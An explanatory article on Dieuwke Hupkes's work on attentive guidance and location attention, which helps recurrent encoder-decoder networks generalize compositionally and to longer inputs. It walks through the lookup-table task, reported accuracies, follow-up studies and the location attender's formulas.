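# Attentive guidance and location attention: Dieuwke Hupkes's early methods for compositional learning

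## The lookup-table task and the models tested on it

Attentive guidance and location attention are two methods for getting neural networks to apply what they have learned to new cases. Both are meant for networks that turn one sequence into another, such as an English sentence into a French one. These networks can score almost perfectly on examples that resemble their training data but fail when familiar pieces appear in a new arrangement or the input is a few symbols longer than usual. Dieuwke Hupkes, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, worked on both methods between 2018 and 2020.

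Attentive guidance, the earlier of the two methods, adds a training signal for which parts of the input a network should attend to. Hupkes, Singh and colleagues (2019) presented it in *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance*, which first appeared in May 2018 and was last revised in July 2019. Hupkes is the first author, but Korrel (2018), in the master's thesis *From Sequence to Attention*, credits the original idea and the first implementation to Anand Kumar Singh, then a fellow student. Dubois, Dagan and colleagues (2020), in *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences*, changed the network itself, giving it a way to pick positions that does not depend on the length of the input. Yann Dubois, then at Cambridge, is the first author, and Hupkes and Elia Bruni share senior authorship. The paper was published in July 2020 at the annual meeting of the Association for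 Computational Linguistics.

### Two kinds of generalization

Compositional generalization means handling new combinations of parts and rules that the learner has encountered separately or in other combinations. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of a visitor who knows how to get from the hotel to the conference site and from the conference site to a restaurant. She can then get from the hotel to the restaurant without anyone showing her the whole route.

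Length generalization means handling sequences longer than any seen in training. For example, anyone who has learned to add short binary numbers can add very long ones, because the procedure for each column stays the same. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), a study of transformers (the type of network behind today's language models), still defines the term this way and cites Dubois's paper for it.

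The two overlap, since a longer chain of familiar steps is also a new combination. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests them separately. One test checks whether a network that has learned "brown dog" and "black cat" can also handle "brown cat" (an example from the philosopher Zoltán Szabó). The other trains the network on short sequences and tests it on long ones.

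### The encoder-decoder model with attention

Both lines of work use recurrent encoder-decoder models. The encoder reads the input one symbol at a time. After each symbol, it updates its hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes the input so far. An input of three symbols therefore produces three encoder states, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$. The decoder is a second recurrent network with its own hidden state, and it writes the output one symbol at a time.

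In the earliest designs, the decoder received only the last encoder state, so everything about the input had to fit into one vector of fixed size. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was why translations got so much worse as sentences got longer, and they gave the decoder access to all the encoder states. On English-to-French translation, with training sentences of up to 50 words, the change raised the score from 17.82 to 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. A version with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, still higher than the older design trained on sentences of up to 50.

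Their mechanism, attention, works as follows at each output step.

1. The decoder compares its current hidden state with each encoder state and gives each input position a score. In Bahdanau's version a small network, trained along with everything else, computes the score.
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are all positive and add up to 1.
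3. The decoder takes the average of the encoder states, each counted according to its weight. The result is the context vector.
4. The context vector goes into the decoder together with the previous output symbol. The decoder updates its hidden state and assigns a probability to every possible next symbol, and the most probable one becomes the output.

The weighted average in the third step is

$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

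where $c_i$ is the context vector at output step $i$, $n$ is the number of input positions, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight of position $j$ at that step.

Suppose the decoder gives an input's three positions the scores 1, 3 and 0. Raising *e* to those powers gives about 2.72, 20.09 and 1, which add up to 23.80. Dividing each by that sum gives the weights 0.114, 0.844 and 0.042. Real encoder states have dozens or hundreds of numbers, but this example uses states with two numbers each, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The context vector is 0.114 × (1, 0) + 0.844 × (0, 1) + 0.042 × (1, 1), or roughly (0.16, 0.89), which is close to the second encoder state with a little of the other two mixed in.

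Ordinary training does not specify which input position should get the weight. The loss, the number that training tries to minimize, compares only the output symbols with the correct ones, so training adjusts the attention weights only to reduce errors in the output. In translation this often works well. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights for "European Economic Area" and found that the network attended to "Area" to write "zone", then moved back one word at a time for the rest of the French phrase. On more artificial tasks, the weights can end up spread over the input with no obvious pattern. Attentive guidance starts from that observation.

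Dubois and colleagues used small networks, scaled down from the best model in the attentive guidance work. The networks represent each input symbol with 64 numbers and have a hidden state of 128 numbers. They use gated recurrent units, a standard kind of recurrent cell that can hold on to information over more steps than the simplest kind.

### The rules of the task

The main test of both methods was a task that Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni devised at Facebook's AI research laboratory and presented in *Memorize or generalize?* (2018). In this task, a lookup table is an arbitrary one-to-one mapping from the eight 3-bit strings (000 to 111) onto the same eight strings. There are 8! = 40,320 such tables, and the experimenter draws a handful at random. Every output of one table is a valid input for every other, so tables can be applied one after another in any order and in chains of any length.

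Suppose table t1 maps 000 to 110, and table t2 maps 110 to 100. Given the input "000 t1 t2", the network must apply t1 to 000 and then apply t2 to the result. The correct output is "000 110 100", which includes the intermediate result, 110.

| Output step | Input symbol needed | Previous output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | none | 000 |
| 2 | t1 | 000 | 110 |
| 3 | t2 | 110 | 100 |

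The table names are listed in the order they are applied, so the network doesn't have to memorize the whole list and work through it backwards. The copying in the first row was not part of the original task. Korrel explains that it makes the input and output equally long, so that each output symbol lines up with exactly one input symbol. Each output therefore has one correct attention target, which experimenters can use to check the attention weights or, as in attentive guidance, to train the network. The original version also fed the network single characters, whereas Hupkes's group treated each bit string and each table name as one symbol.

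Eight tables give 64 single lookups and 64 ordered pairs of tables. Each pair makes one two-step problem for each starting string, for a total of 512. The attentive guidance experiments put all the single lookups into the training set and held back various groups of two-step problems for testing. Dubois and colleagues used six tables, trained on chains of up to four, and went on to longer, reversed and noisy versions. Their network also had to end its own output by writing an end-of-sequence token, whereas in the attentive guidance experiments the output ended automatically after the right number of steps.

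The task is useful because each table has eight entries with no pattern in them, so a network can only memorise them. Once it gets all the single lookups right, it has every fact it needs for any chain. If it then fails on a pair of tables that it has not practised together, it lacks the step of feeding one table's result into the next. Results on natural language are harder to interpret. Hupkes and colleagues point out in *Compositionality decomposed* that a failure there may only mean that the data gave the network too little reason to learn the rule, and that a success may come from memory and shortcuts.

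It may be unfair to call the failure a mistake, since more than one rule can fit the training examples. Korrel retells an example from the psychologist Gary Marcus in which people and networks see 3-bit strings copied from input to output, and every training string ends in 0. Given 111, people answer 111 and networks output 110. But "copy the first two bits, then write 0" fits the training examples exactly as well as "copy everything", and the networks would have been correct if the test had followed that rule. Similarly, a network that memorizes every lookup-table example separately has met its training objective. This argument seems right, and it means that a preference for chaining has to come from whoever designs the network or its training. Attentive guidance adds this preference through training, and location attention does so through the network's design.

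The task remained difficult for standard transformers, which failed to generalize on it in *The Neural Data Router* (2021). A version with modified attention and gating solved it perfectly.

### How rarely ordinary training finds the chaining solution

Liška and colleagues first tested whether a recurrent network could represent a chaining solution. They designed a 29-unit code for the hidden state by hand, with separate groups of units for the current table, the next table, the current bit string, the position in the output and the bits written so far. They trained the network to produce the right code at every step, then froze that part and trained the remaining connections on single lookups only. The network answered 96% of all single and two-table problems correctly, although it had never trained on the answers to a two-table problem. This showed that the network had the capacity to represent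 a chaining solution. But because the supervision had supplied the whole procedure, the result leaves open whether a network would find one from inputs and outputs alone.

For that they trained 50,000 networks, each from its own random starting weights. These were single recurrent networks without attention (60 recurrent units and a further layer of 10), so the figures do not carry over directly to the encoder-decoder models described above. Each network trained for a million episodes on the eight single tables and another million on a mix of single tables and pairs. For each of the 64 pairs, the researchers held back two of the eight starting strings, which gave 128 test problems. This is a mild test, since each network had already trained on every pair with the other six strings.

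By the end of training, most of the networks had mastered the problems they had seen. On the 128 held-back problems, they averaged 19.60%. About 2% of them got more than 80% right, and 0.75%, or some 375 networks, got more than 90%. When the training prompts for pairs had no consistent relation to the tables, networks averaged 4.56% and none came close to the top scores. So ordinary training can find a solution that generalizes, but one would have to train well over a hundred networks to expect a single good one. Choosing the starting weights more carefully would not have helped. The researchers retrained a thousand times from the starting weights of a network that had generalized perfectly, and a thousand times from those of one that had failed, and the odds of success were the same. They attributed the difference in outcomes to the random order of the training examples.

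A control experiment showed that even the successful networks were less compositional than they seemed. In the normal prompts, "gc" means table g followed by table c. Liška and colleagues trained another 5,000 networks on prompts in which the names changed their meaning inside pairs. For example, "db" might always stand for table a followed by table h, while d and b kept their usual meanings when they appeared alone. A network that processed "db" as "d, then b" should have done much worse on these prompts, because what it had learned about d and b would mislead it, but the spread of scores hardly changed.

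The successful networks had apparently memorized each two-letter code as an arbitrary label. Once they recognized the label, they may well have chained two tables internally, because it is hard to see how else they got the held-back strings right. But they did not work out which tables to chain by reading the names. Two other results support this. The networks did poorly on pairs of tables that the researchers had held back entirely. And among 7,000 networks trained only on pairs, with no practice on single tables, 5.55% scored above 90%, roughly seven times the share in the main experiment (though more of them also did no better than the baseline). The successful networks in the main experiment had probably built their own versions of the tables while learning the pairs, and made little use of the ones they had learned first.

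Liška and colleagues planned to try evolutionary search next, which would select networks directly for success on held-back combinations, a goal that is hard to express in a form that gradient-based training can use. Germán Kruszewski, the second author, also worked with Hupkes on the attentive guidance paper, which kept gradient-based training but gave it more information.

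## Attentive guidance: training a model where to look

Hupkes and colleagues developed attentive guidance because they suspected that ordinary training rarely finds the chaining solution for one reason, which is that recurrent networks cannot tell meaningful patterns in their data from accidental ones. Their example is "the man with the hat walks in the park". The last four words form a unit that a speaker can reuse elsewhere, while "hat walks in" does not, however often it occurs in a corpus. Inputs and outputs alone give a network little basis for treating the two strings differently. In the route example, the network might memorize the trip from hotel to conference site to restaurant as a single item, and then fail to get to the restaurant after arriving at the conference site from a gym.

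Attentive guidance supplies the missing information during training. In the first version of the paper, Hupkes and colleagues compare this to teaching a child to read. A parent points at single letters, says how they sound and shows how they make up a word, rather than only reading out longer and longer texts. In an encoder-decoder model, the attention weights are the natural place to give this kind of guidance.

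### The attention loss

To the ordinary loss on the output symbols, attentive guidance adds a second one, which compares the attention weights with a target pattern:

$$\mathcal{L}_{AG} = -\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{n} g_{ij} \log \alpha_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the number of output steps. As in the formula for the context vector, $n$ is the number of input positions and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the model's weight on position $j$ at output step $i$. The target $g_{ij}$ is 1 if position $j$ is the correct one to attend to at step $i$, and 0 otherwise. The formula is the cross-entropy, which networks also commonly use for their output symbols.

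For the input "000 t1 t2", the network should apply t1 at the second output step, so the target is (0, 1, 0). If the model's attention weights are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the loss for this step is −log 0.4, or about 0.92, because the two terms with a target of 0 vanish. If the weight on t1 rose to 0.9, the loss would fall to about 0.11. The weights on the wrong symbols don't appear in the loss, but they fall as the weight on t1 rises because all the weights must add up to 1. Training raises the score that t1 has before the softmax in proportion to 0.6 (the target of 1 minus the weight of 0.4) and lowers the other two scores in proportion to 0.3 each.

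The target pattern for the whole problem is 0 1 2, with position 0 for the bit string, 1 for t1 and 2 for t2. The training objective is a weighted sum of the attention loss and the ordinary output loss. After training, the guided model computes its own attention without the targets. It has the same encoder-decoder architecture as the baseline, which is trained without the attention loss.

These labels convey only that the input consists of separate symbols and that the network should use them one at a time, in order. They contain no information about what any table does, because every two-table problem has the same pattern.

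### Four test sets

From the 512 two-table problems, Hupkes and colleagues held back four groups for testing, listed here from easiest to hardest.

- **Held-out inputs.** The network has practised the pair of tables, but not with this starting string. This was also the main test of Liška and colleagues.
- **Held-out compositions.** Eight pairs are missing from training altogether, although the network has practised each of their tables in other pairs.
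- **Held-out tables.** One of the two tables is t7 or t8, which the network has met only in single lookups. There are 24 such pairs.
- **New compositions.** Both tables come from t7 and t8, which leaves four pairs and 32 problems.

The last version of the paper drops the fourth set. One of its figure captions describes held-out tables as the easiest condition. This must be a mistake, because held-out tables are the hardest of the three remaining conditions.

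### Results at the training length

Hupkes and colleagues first ran a grid search, training three networks for every combination of several layer sizes and attention designs. The baselines learned the training problems almost perfectly, but no baseline configuration averaged above 30% on the held-out data. That is still far better than the 0.2% or so expected from guessing. Even the smallest guided models beat the largest baselines, though guided models needed a large hidden layer to generalize well. The baselines also overfitted, as their loss on held-out problems rose with continued training, which never happened with the guided models.

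The clearest figures come from a follow-up paper, *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks* (2019), in which Baan, Leible and colleagues trained five guided models and five baselines. The table gives the lowest and highest sequence accuracy, which is the share of outputs with every symbol correct.

| Test set | Guided models | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out inputs | 100% | 20–23% |
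| Held-out compositions | 100% | 16–25% |
| Held-out tables | 85–98% | 3–7% |
| New compositions | 69–97% | 0–6% |

The last row covers only 32 problems, so 97% means one mistake, 69% means ten, and the best baseline got two answers right. Baan and colleagues gave both kinds of model the layer sizes that had worked best for guided models. This was a little unfair to the baselines, but the grid search had already shown that they would have failed with other sizes too.

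Concentrating attention on one symbol evidently doesn't help much unless training also gives the model information about which symbol it should be. Baselines tend to spread their weights over the whole input, so Hupkes and colleagues tested whether sharper attention alone explained the benefit. They trained unguided models with Gumbel-softmax, a variant of softmax that uses random noise to push nearly all the weight onto one position, and found no similar improvement.

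The gain was smaller on a second task, symbol rewriting, which Noah Weber and colleagues had devised. The network replaces each input symbol, one of 40, with three output symbols from that symbol's own alphabet. Each of the three can take 16 values. The attention target repeats each position three times, so an input of three symbols has the pattern 0 0 0 1 1 1 2 2 2. The training inputs had five to ten symbols and no repeats, and the tests added repeated symbols as well as shorter and longer inputs. Across 50 training runs each, guided models were more accurate on every test set and varied less between runs. But they did not fully solve the task, and they overfitted here too. Each input has many valid outputs, but only the one in the data set counts as correct in the training loss.

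### What guidance changed inside the network

A guided model and a baseline have the same parts, so Baan and colleagues could compare them almost unit by unit. They trained a linear classifier to read the current table's name from the encoder's hidden state, and counted how many of the 512 units the classifier needed to reach 95% of its full accuracy. On average, it needed two units in guided models and 35 in baselines.

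A classifier with access to all the baseline encoder's units still identified the table 98% of the time, so the encoder had kept the information. The difference was bigger in the decoder, which has to use the table. The decoder's gates control how much old information a recurrent cell keeps and how much new information it lets in. A classifier given these gates identified the current table perfectly in guided models, but only about 50% of the time in baselines. Always guessing the most common table would be right 12.5% of the time. This fits the idea that a baseline treats "t1 t2" as one arbitrary label, much as Liška and colleagues had concluded about their own networks.

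In another experiment, Baan and colleagues swapped parts between guided and baseline models, froze them and retrained the rest. A guided model's accuracy on new compositions fell from 82% to 17% with a baseline's encoder, and to 12% with a baseline's decoder. Baselines that received a guided encoder or decoder stayed at 2%, so a guided component is not enough to make ordinary training find the chaining solution. Some swaps helped guided models, which reached 91% with the baseline's recurrent decoder weights. Baan and colleagues suggest that the attention loss may be a poor training signal for some parts of the network.

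They also cut guided models down to the 5% of neurons with the strongest connections, about 26 each in the encoder and decoder. Accuracy on new compositions dropped to 12.4%, so the weakly connected neurons had contributed to performance. After 20 more epochs (passes through the training data), the small networks reached 92.5%, compared with 82.3% for the full ones. Part of that gain could come from the extra training rather than the pruning. But a couple of dozen neurons can clearly implement a chaining solution, so it is odd that guided models need a large hidden layer to learn one. Baan and colleagues left that question open.

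### Doing without the labels

The main objection to attentive guidance is that someone has to know the correct attention pattern, which is trivial for lookup tables but often impossible for real data. Hupkes and colleagues call this "a strong limitation" and propose either finding useful signals in existing data, such as the intonation of speech, or building the effect of guidance into the architecture.

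The second route led to Seq2attn. In *Transcoding compositionally*, Korrel, Dankers and colleagues (2019) designed it so that the decoder can do little except process one symbol at a time. Seq2attn differs from the standard model in four ways.

1. A third recurrent network, the transcoder, sits between the encoder and the decoder and chooses where to attend.
2. Gumbel-softmax makes each choice all-or-nothing, so that exactly one input symbol gets through.
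3. The decoder receives the embedding of that symbol, meaning the numbers that represent the symbol on its own. A standard decoder receives the encoder's hidden state, which also contains traces of everything before it. Seq2attn's decoder doesn't get the encoder's final state either, but starts from a fixed vector learned in training.
4. The model multiplies the decoder's hidden state, number by number, by the embedding of the chosen symbol. This ties each output more closely to that symbol.

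Ten Seq2attn models all scored 100% on held-out inputs, held-out compositions and held-out tables, without attention labels. Seq2attn therefore removed the need for labels on this task, and it also beat guided models on held-out tables. The baselines averaged 38%, 43% and 8% on the same three tests. The first two figures are higher than in the earlier studies, probably because Korrel and colleagues searched a wider range of settings.

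No smaller set of the changes worked as well. All-or-nothing attention alone did not change the baseline's performance, which matches the earlier control. Adding the transcoder and the symbol embeddings without the other two changes gave 100% on the first two sets but only 41% on held-out tables. With every change except Gumbel-softmax, the average was 67% on all three sets, and the spread is consistent with two perfect runs and one total failure. All-or-nothing attention therefore seems to matter once the rest of the network depends on it.

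Korrel and colleagues also tested how strongly the models were biased toward the rule over memorization. They gave three of the eight "t1 t2" problems wrong answers in the training set. Early in training, Seq2attn models applied the rule to as many as all eight problems, including the three whose training answers contradicted it. They memorized the exceptions only later. Baselines learned the exceptions without first showing much sign of a rule.

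The design helped less on SCAN, a harder task in which a model translates commands such as "jump after walk left twice" into sequences of actions. When the training data contained "jump", "around" and "right" but never a verb followed by "around right", Seq2attn got 36% of the test commands correct and the baseline got 0.3%. Most of Seq2attn's errors occurred because the training data had paired "around" only with "left", so the model turned left whenever it attended to "around". Attentive guidance was meant to exclude accidental patterns like this one, but an architecture that picks out single words did not prevent it.

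### Attention supervision on questions in English

Other groups kept the extra loss but used software to produce the labels. Their task was semantic parsing, turning a question into a program such as a database query. A word aligner, a tool from older machine translation research, estimates which word in the question corresponds to which symbol in the program. In *Improving Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Oren, Herzig and colleagues (2020) trained the attention to match those estimates. When the aligner picks a single word, their loss is the same as the one above.

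They tested on programs whose structure did not occur in training. Averaged over four sets of database questions, attention supervision raised the share of exactly correct programs from 10.8% to 18.5%. Adding better word representations and a record of which words the decoder had already attended to raised this to 25.4%. The plain model scored 74.9% on questions with familiar program structures, so most of the gap remained. On a fifth data set, DROP, which asks about paragraphs of text, the plain model's score fell from 1.6% to 1.3% with attention supervision.

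Zheng and Lapata (2020), in *Compositional Generalization via Semantic Tagging*, tried the same kind of supervision with their own alignments. For one recurrent model, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 59.7% on flight questions but fell from 48.5% to 46.9% on geography questions that used a different query language. The results were also sensitive to the weight of the attention loss. In 2018, Hupkes and colleagues had reported trouble balancing the two losses on a task with perfect labels.

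Part of the problem may lie in aligning single words. Yin, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Generalization for Neural Semantic Parsing via Span-level Supervised Attention*, aligned whole phrases with whole pieces of program. Their models learned to schedule meetings and to answer questions about who works with whom, and then had to handle requests that combined the two. With 16 combined examples in training, accuracy on such requests was 33.6% without supervision, 39.7% with word alignments and 46.8% with phrase alignments. With 128 examples, the gain from phrase alignments shrank to three points. They gave no average gain on CFQ, a large set of artificial questions about films and people, and a gain of less than one point on flight questions. Yin and colleagues attribute some of this to noisy alignments. A database query often contains joining steps that no word in the question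 expresses, so the model has no correct word to attend to for those steps.

These results suggest that attention supervision is worth using when labelled combinations are scarce and the input words align clearly with the output. The near-perfect scores on lookup tables depended on this alignment, which always holds in that task.

### Whether scale is enough

Neural networks have since become vastly larger and may no longer need this kind of help. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measured how often models fail on a two-step problem when they can do each step separately. The failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to 39% for the largest, with 405 billion, but did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion. For o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in steps before it answers, the rate was 18%. These models are now old, so the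 figures are a poor guide to current systems, but they suggest that beyond a certain size, working through intermediate steps helps more than adding parameters. The lookup-table task also makes the network write out its intermediate result.

Training on success alone can also work, at least for a model that has already learned a lot. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on small language models playing Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The researchers removed every problem whose solution had the form A/B + C or any four-number extension of that form. The models learned to produce these forms anyway.

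The most direct test is *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025), which trained plain feedforward networks, without attention, on artificial tasks that each combine a few modules from a larger set. With more data and larger networks, the models generalized to combinations absent from training, and the number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. The internal pattern resembled what Baan and colleagues had found. A linear classifier could identify which modules a task used in networks that generalized, while the deeper layers of networks that failed lost this information even when it was explicit in the input.

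The result depends on which combinations the training data covers. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found the same for image models, which benefited from a greater variety of combinations rather than from data quantity alone. Redhardt and colleagues showed that generalization suffers if some modules never occur together with the rest, because different sets of modules can then fit the training data equally well.

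That is close to the situation of t7 and t8 in the held-out tables test, since the network is trained on them only individually, never in a pair with another table. The parallel is loose, because Redhardt's modules add together, while lookup tables are applied one after another. Still, it suggests that a bigger network with more data of the same kind would not reliably have passed this test, on which guided models scored 85 to 98%. Adding a few pairs with t7 and t8 to the training set might have helped more, and in most practical cases that would be easier than labelling attention.

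## Why longer inputs failed, and how location attention works

The guided models had trained on chains of one or two tables. When Korrel tested chains of three to ten, accuracy collapsed at three, and both guided and baseline models could solve almost none of the longer chains. Perhaps training on at most two tables gives a model too little evidence that chains can be longer, so he also trained models on chains of up to five, but they still failed on longer ones.

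Hupkes and colleagues also saw the attention weights spread out over the input as the chains grew. In one of Korrel's plots, misplaced attention on a three-table problem leads the model to write its end-of-sequence token too early. Korrel's models had to write this token, unlike those in the paper. But blurred attention could be a cause of the failure or a symptom of it. The models might have learned a way of chaining that only works for two tables, or they might have learned a general one and failed only at finding the right symbol to apply next.

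### Oracle guidance

Oracle guidance separates these two explanations. It replaces the model's own attention weights with the correct pattern, including at test time. Models trained this way could handle much longer chains. Korrel then gave the correct weights, only at test time, to models trained with ordinary attentive guidance, and they did about as well.

This second result is more informative because the rest of the network was unchanged after training with attentive guidance. The encoder and decoder could evidently process long chains all along, but the network failed to produce the right attention pattern. Hupkes and colleagues report that oracle guidance almost always gave perfect accuracy, both on symbol rewriting and on very long lookup-table chains. They suggested using separate models to produce the outputs and the attention. The transcoder in Seq2attn is one way to do this.

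The oracle also shows the model when to stop, because the last attention target in Korrel's version of the task is the full stop at the end of the input. His result is therefore weak evidence that a model could end a long output correctly by itself. Ending long outputs correctly later became a problem for location attention.

Korrel ran the same comparison on SCAN, a task that involves translating commands into actions. In its length test, the training commands require at most 22 actions and the test commands up to 48. Averaged over ten runs, the baseline got 8.31% of the test commands right, the guided model 13.43% and the oracle model 100%. The guided model scored below the 20.8% that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who devised SCAN, had already reached without guidance.

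The 100% result is less impressive because Korrel's target patterns already work out what "twice" means. They link every action to the word that names it, so the pattern for "walk left twice" points to "left", "walk", "left" and "walk" in turn. The model then only has to translate one word at a time (turn left, walk, turn left, walk). Korrel concedes that producing the pattern may be as hard as solving the original task. The lookup-table result is stronger evidence because the pattern there contains no information about the tables' entries.

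Correct attention was also not always enough. In another SCAN experiment, "jump" appeared in the training data only as a command on its own, but the test data used it in longer commands. The oracle model scored 0.06%, although it attended to the right word.

Oracle guidance helps identify which part of a model fails, but it can't be deployed because someone would have to supply the correct attention pattern for every new input before the model answered. A very short program could supply the pattern for lookup tables, but it would be doing the part of the task that the model can't. For translation, a word aligner normally needs the finished translation first. Korrel treats the oracle scores as an upper bound on what better attention could achieve.

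### What counts as extrapolation

Dubois and colleagues took up the problem of producing the right pattern on longer inputs. They first defined extrapolation, a word that researchers often use loosely. Describe each example by a list of numbers, its features, and note the smallest and largest value that each feature takes in the training data. A test example $x^*$ requires extrapolation if at least one feature $k$ falls outside its range:

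$$x^*_k < \min_m x^{(m)}_k \quad \text{or} \quad x^*_k > \max_m x^{(m)}_k$$

where $x^{(m)}$ is the $m$-th training example. With two features, the training ranges form a rectangle, and everything outside it is extrapolation. If the number of tables is a feature and the training chains have one to four, a chain of five is outside.

New combinations of familiar values fall inside the rectangle, so they count as interpolation. If a model has been trained on "brown dog" and "black cat", for example, "brown cat" lies in a corner of the rectangle. This definition of extrapolation therefore covers length generalization but leaves out much of compositional generalization. Dubois and colleagues justify the rectangle by saying that a model that extrapolates beyond it would also extrapolate beyond tighter boundaries around the data. This seems backwards, because a tighter boundary can exclude the corners,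 and success outside the rectangle is no evidence that a model can handle them.

They then assume that a neural network will fail whenever its inputs or internal values leave the training range. They argue that infinitely many functions match the correct one inside that range and differ from it outside, so a network is extremely unlikely to learn the right one unless something else constrains it. This is too strong as a general law, since a straight line fitted to points on a straight line is correct everywhere. But it leads to the sensible design rule of keeping the network's internal values within their training range, however long the input gets.

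### Why content attention has to count

The attention described so far is content attention, which picks input positions by what they contain. Dubois and colleagues compare it to a translator who has read a scientific paper for the main point and then goes back to find a technical term, knowing what to look for. Location attention picks positions by where they are in the input. In German the verb comes at the end of a subordinate clause, so someone translating into English might go straight to the last word.

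Lookup tables need the second kind. In the input "000 t1 t1 t2", the decoder needs the first t1 at one step and the second t1 at the next. Content attention can distinguish these identical symbols only if the encoder states also encode position, for example as a number that grows with every symbol, and the decoder keeps a matching count of the outputs it has written.

Networks can learn such counters, which work within the training lengths. Dubois and colleagues think this is why few people had used location attention in encoder-decoder models. In the basic version of their task, the training inputs had at most six symbols (a bit string, four tables and a full stop). At the seventh symbol, a counter goes beyond any value it had in training, and the match between encoder and decoder becomes unreliable. They note that this may depend on the type of recurrent cell, but it held for both types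 they tried. This failure would also explain why Korrel's longer training chains didn't help, since they only move the point at which the counter fails.

Dubois and colleagues set three requirements for a replacement. It must not depend on any feature whose values on longer inputs fall outside the range seen in training. It must be able to learn complex patterns of position, including reading backwards. It must still be able to find a symbol by its content, because many tasks depend on what the words mean.

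By their account, existing methods met only some of these. One early form of location attention worked only for inputs of the same length. The Neural Turing Machine, a network with an external memory, shifts its attention by a predicted number of steps. This works at any length, but on its own it can't go directly to a given position, such as the third word. The position codes in transformers also don't support a rule like "look at the third word" on inputs longer than those in training.

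### The location attender

The new module, the location attender, first gives each input symbol a relative position:

$$r_j = \frac{j-1}{n-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of input symbols and $j$ runs from 1 to $n$. The first symbol is always at 0 and the last at 1, however many lie between them. At each output step $i$, the module centres a bell curve at a point $\mu_i$ on this line, with a width $\sigma_i$. Symbols near the centre get most of the attention:

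$$\lambda_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(-\frac{(r_j-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\exp\left(-\frac{(r_k-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)}$$

The shape loosely imitates human vision, which is sharp at the centre of gaze and vague around it.

The division makes the weights add up to 1. Dubois and colleagues leave it out of their printed formula and give only the height of the bell curve, although they define attention weights as probabilities. Without the division, a single weight could exceed 7 in the example below. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2023) include the division when they restate the mechanism to build on it in *Monotonic Location Attention for Length Generalization*.

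If the network predicted the centre directly, it could learn to look halfway along the input but not at the second symbol, which is at 0.25 in an input of five symbols and at 0.1 in an input of eleven. The module therefore builds the centre from three parts:

$$\mu_i = \mathrm{clamp}\left(u_i\, p_{i-1} + k_i\,\frac{1}{n-1} + b_i\cdot 1\right)$$

The first part, $p_{i-1}$, is the position that the model attended to at the previous output step, averaged according to the attention weights:

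$$p_{i-1} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{i-1,j}\, r_j$$

The second part, $1/(n-1)$, is the distance between neighbouring symbols, and $k_i$ is the number of steps to take. The third part is the constant 1, the position of the last symbol. $u_i$ and $b_i$ are gates between 0 and 1 that determine how much of the previous position and of the constant to use. If the result is below 0 or above 1, the clamp removes most of the excess but keeps a small fraction so that training can still correct the value.

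Different settings produce different kinds of rule. With both gates at 0 and two steps, the model focuses on the third symbol of any input. With only the constant's gate on, at 0.5, it focuses on the middle. To read backwards, the model can start at the end by turning the constant's gate fully on, then move −1 step from the previous position each time.

The step count has to be close to a whole number, or the focus would land between two symbols. Ordinary rounding would achieve this, but its output stays flat and then jumps, so gradient-based training gets no indication of which way to adjust it. Dubois and colleagues use a "soft staircase" instead:

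$$\mathrm{softstair}(x) = \lfloor x \rfloor + \mathrm{sigmoid}\bigl(20\,(x - \lfloor x \rfloor - 0.5)\bigr)$$

where $\lfloor x \rfloor$ is the floor of $x$, the largest whole number that is not above it, and the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An input of 1.8 gives about 1.998 and an input of 1.2 gives about 1.002. Between them is a steep but continuous slope. Two other ways of getting whole numbers did slightly worse, and they required a maximum number of steps fixed in advance.

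The last ingredient is the width:

$$\sigma_i = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot \omega_i) + 0.27}{n}$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0, so the width is always at least $0.27/n$, which prevents division by zero in the bell curve. Dividing by $n$ makes the curve cover roughly the same number of symbols whatever the length of the input. The vector $\omega_i$ is the hidden state of a small gated recurrent network inside the module. This network takes the decoder's state as input at each output step. The gates and the step count are also computed from $\omega_i$, each with its own learned weights, and $w$ is another set of learned weights. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea later replaced the recurrent network with a single linear layer because they had not found the recurrent network effective.

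### The same rule at five and eleven symbols

The input "000 t1 t1 t2 ." has five symbols, including the final full stop. The distance between neighbours is 1/4 = 0.25, and the minimum width is 0.27/5 = 0.054. At the first output step, both gates and the step count are 0, so the module focuses on the bit string. After that, the module adds one step to its previous position each time, with $u_i = 1$, $k_i = 1$ and $b_i = 0$.

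| Output step | Centre of the bell curve | Symbol in focus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 000 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | first t1 |
| 3 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | second t1 |
| 4 | 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75 | t2 |
| 5 | 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 | full stop |

A neighbouring symbol is 0.25/0.054, or about 4.6, widths from the centre. Its weight is exp(−4.63²/2), or about 0.00002, times the peak weight, so the model in effect attends to one symbol at a time. The two copies of t1 cause no difficulty because the rule doesn't depend on what the symbols are.

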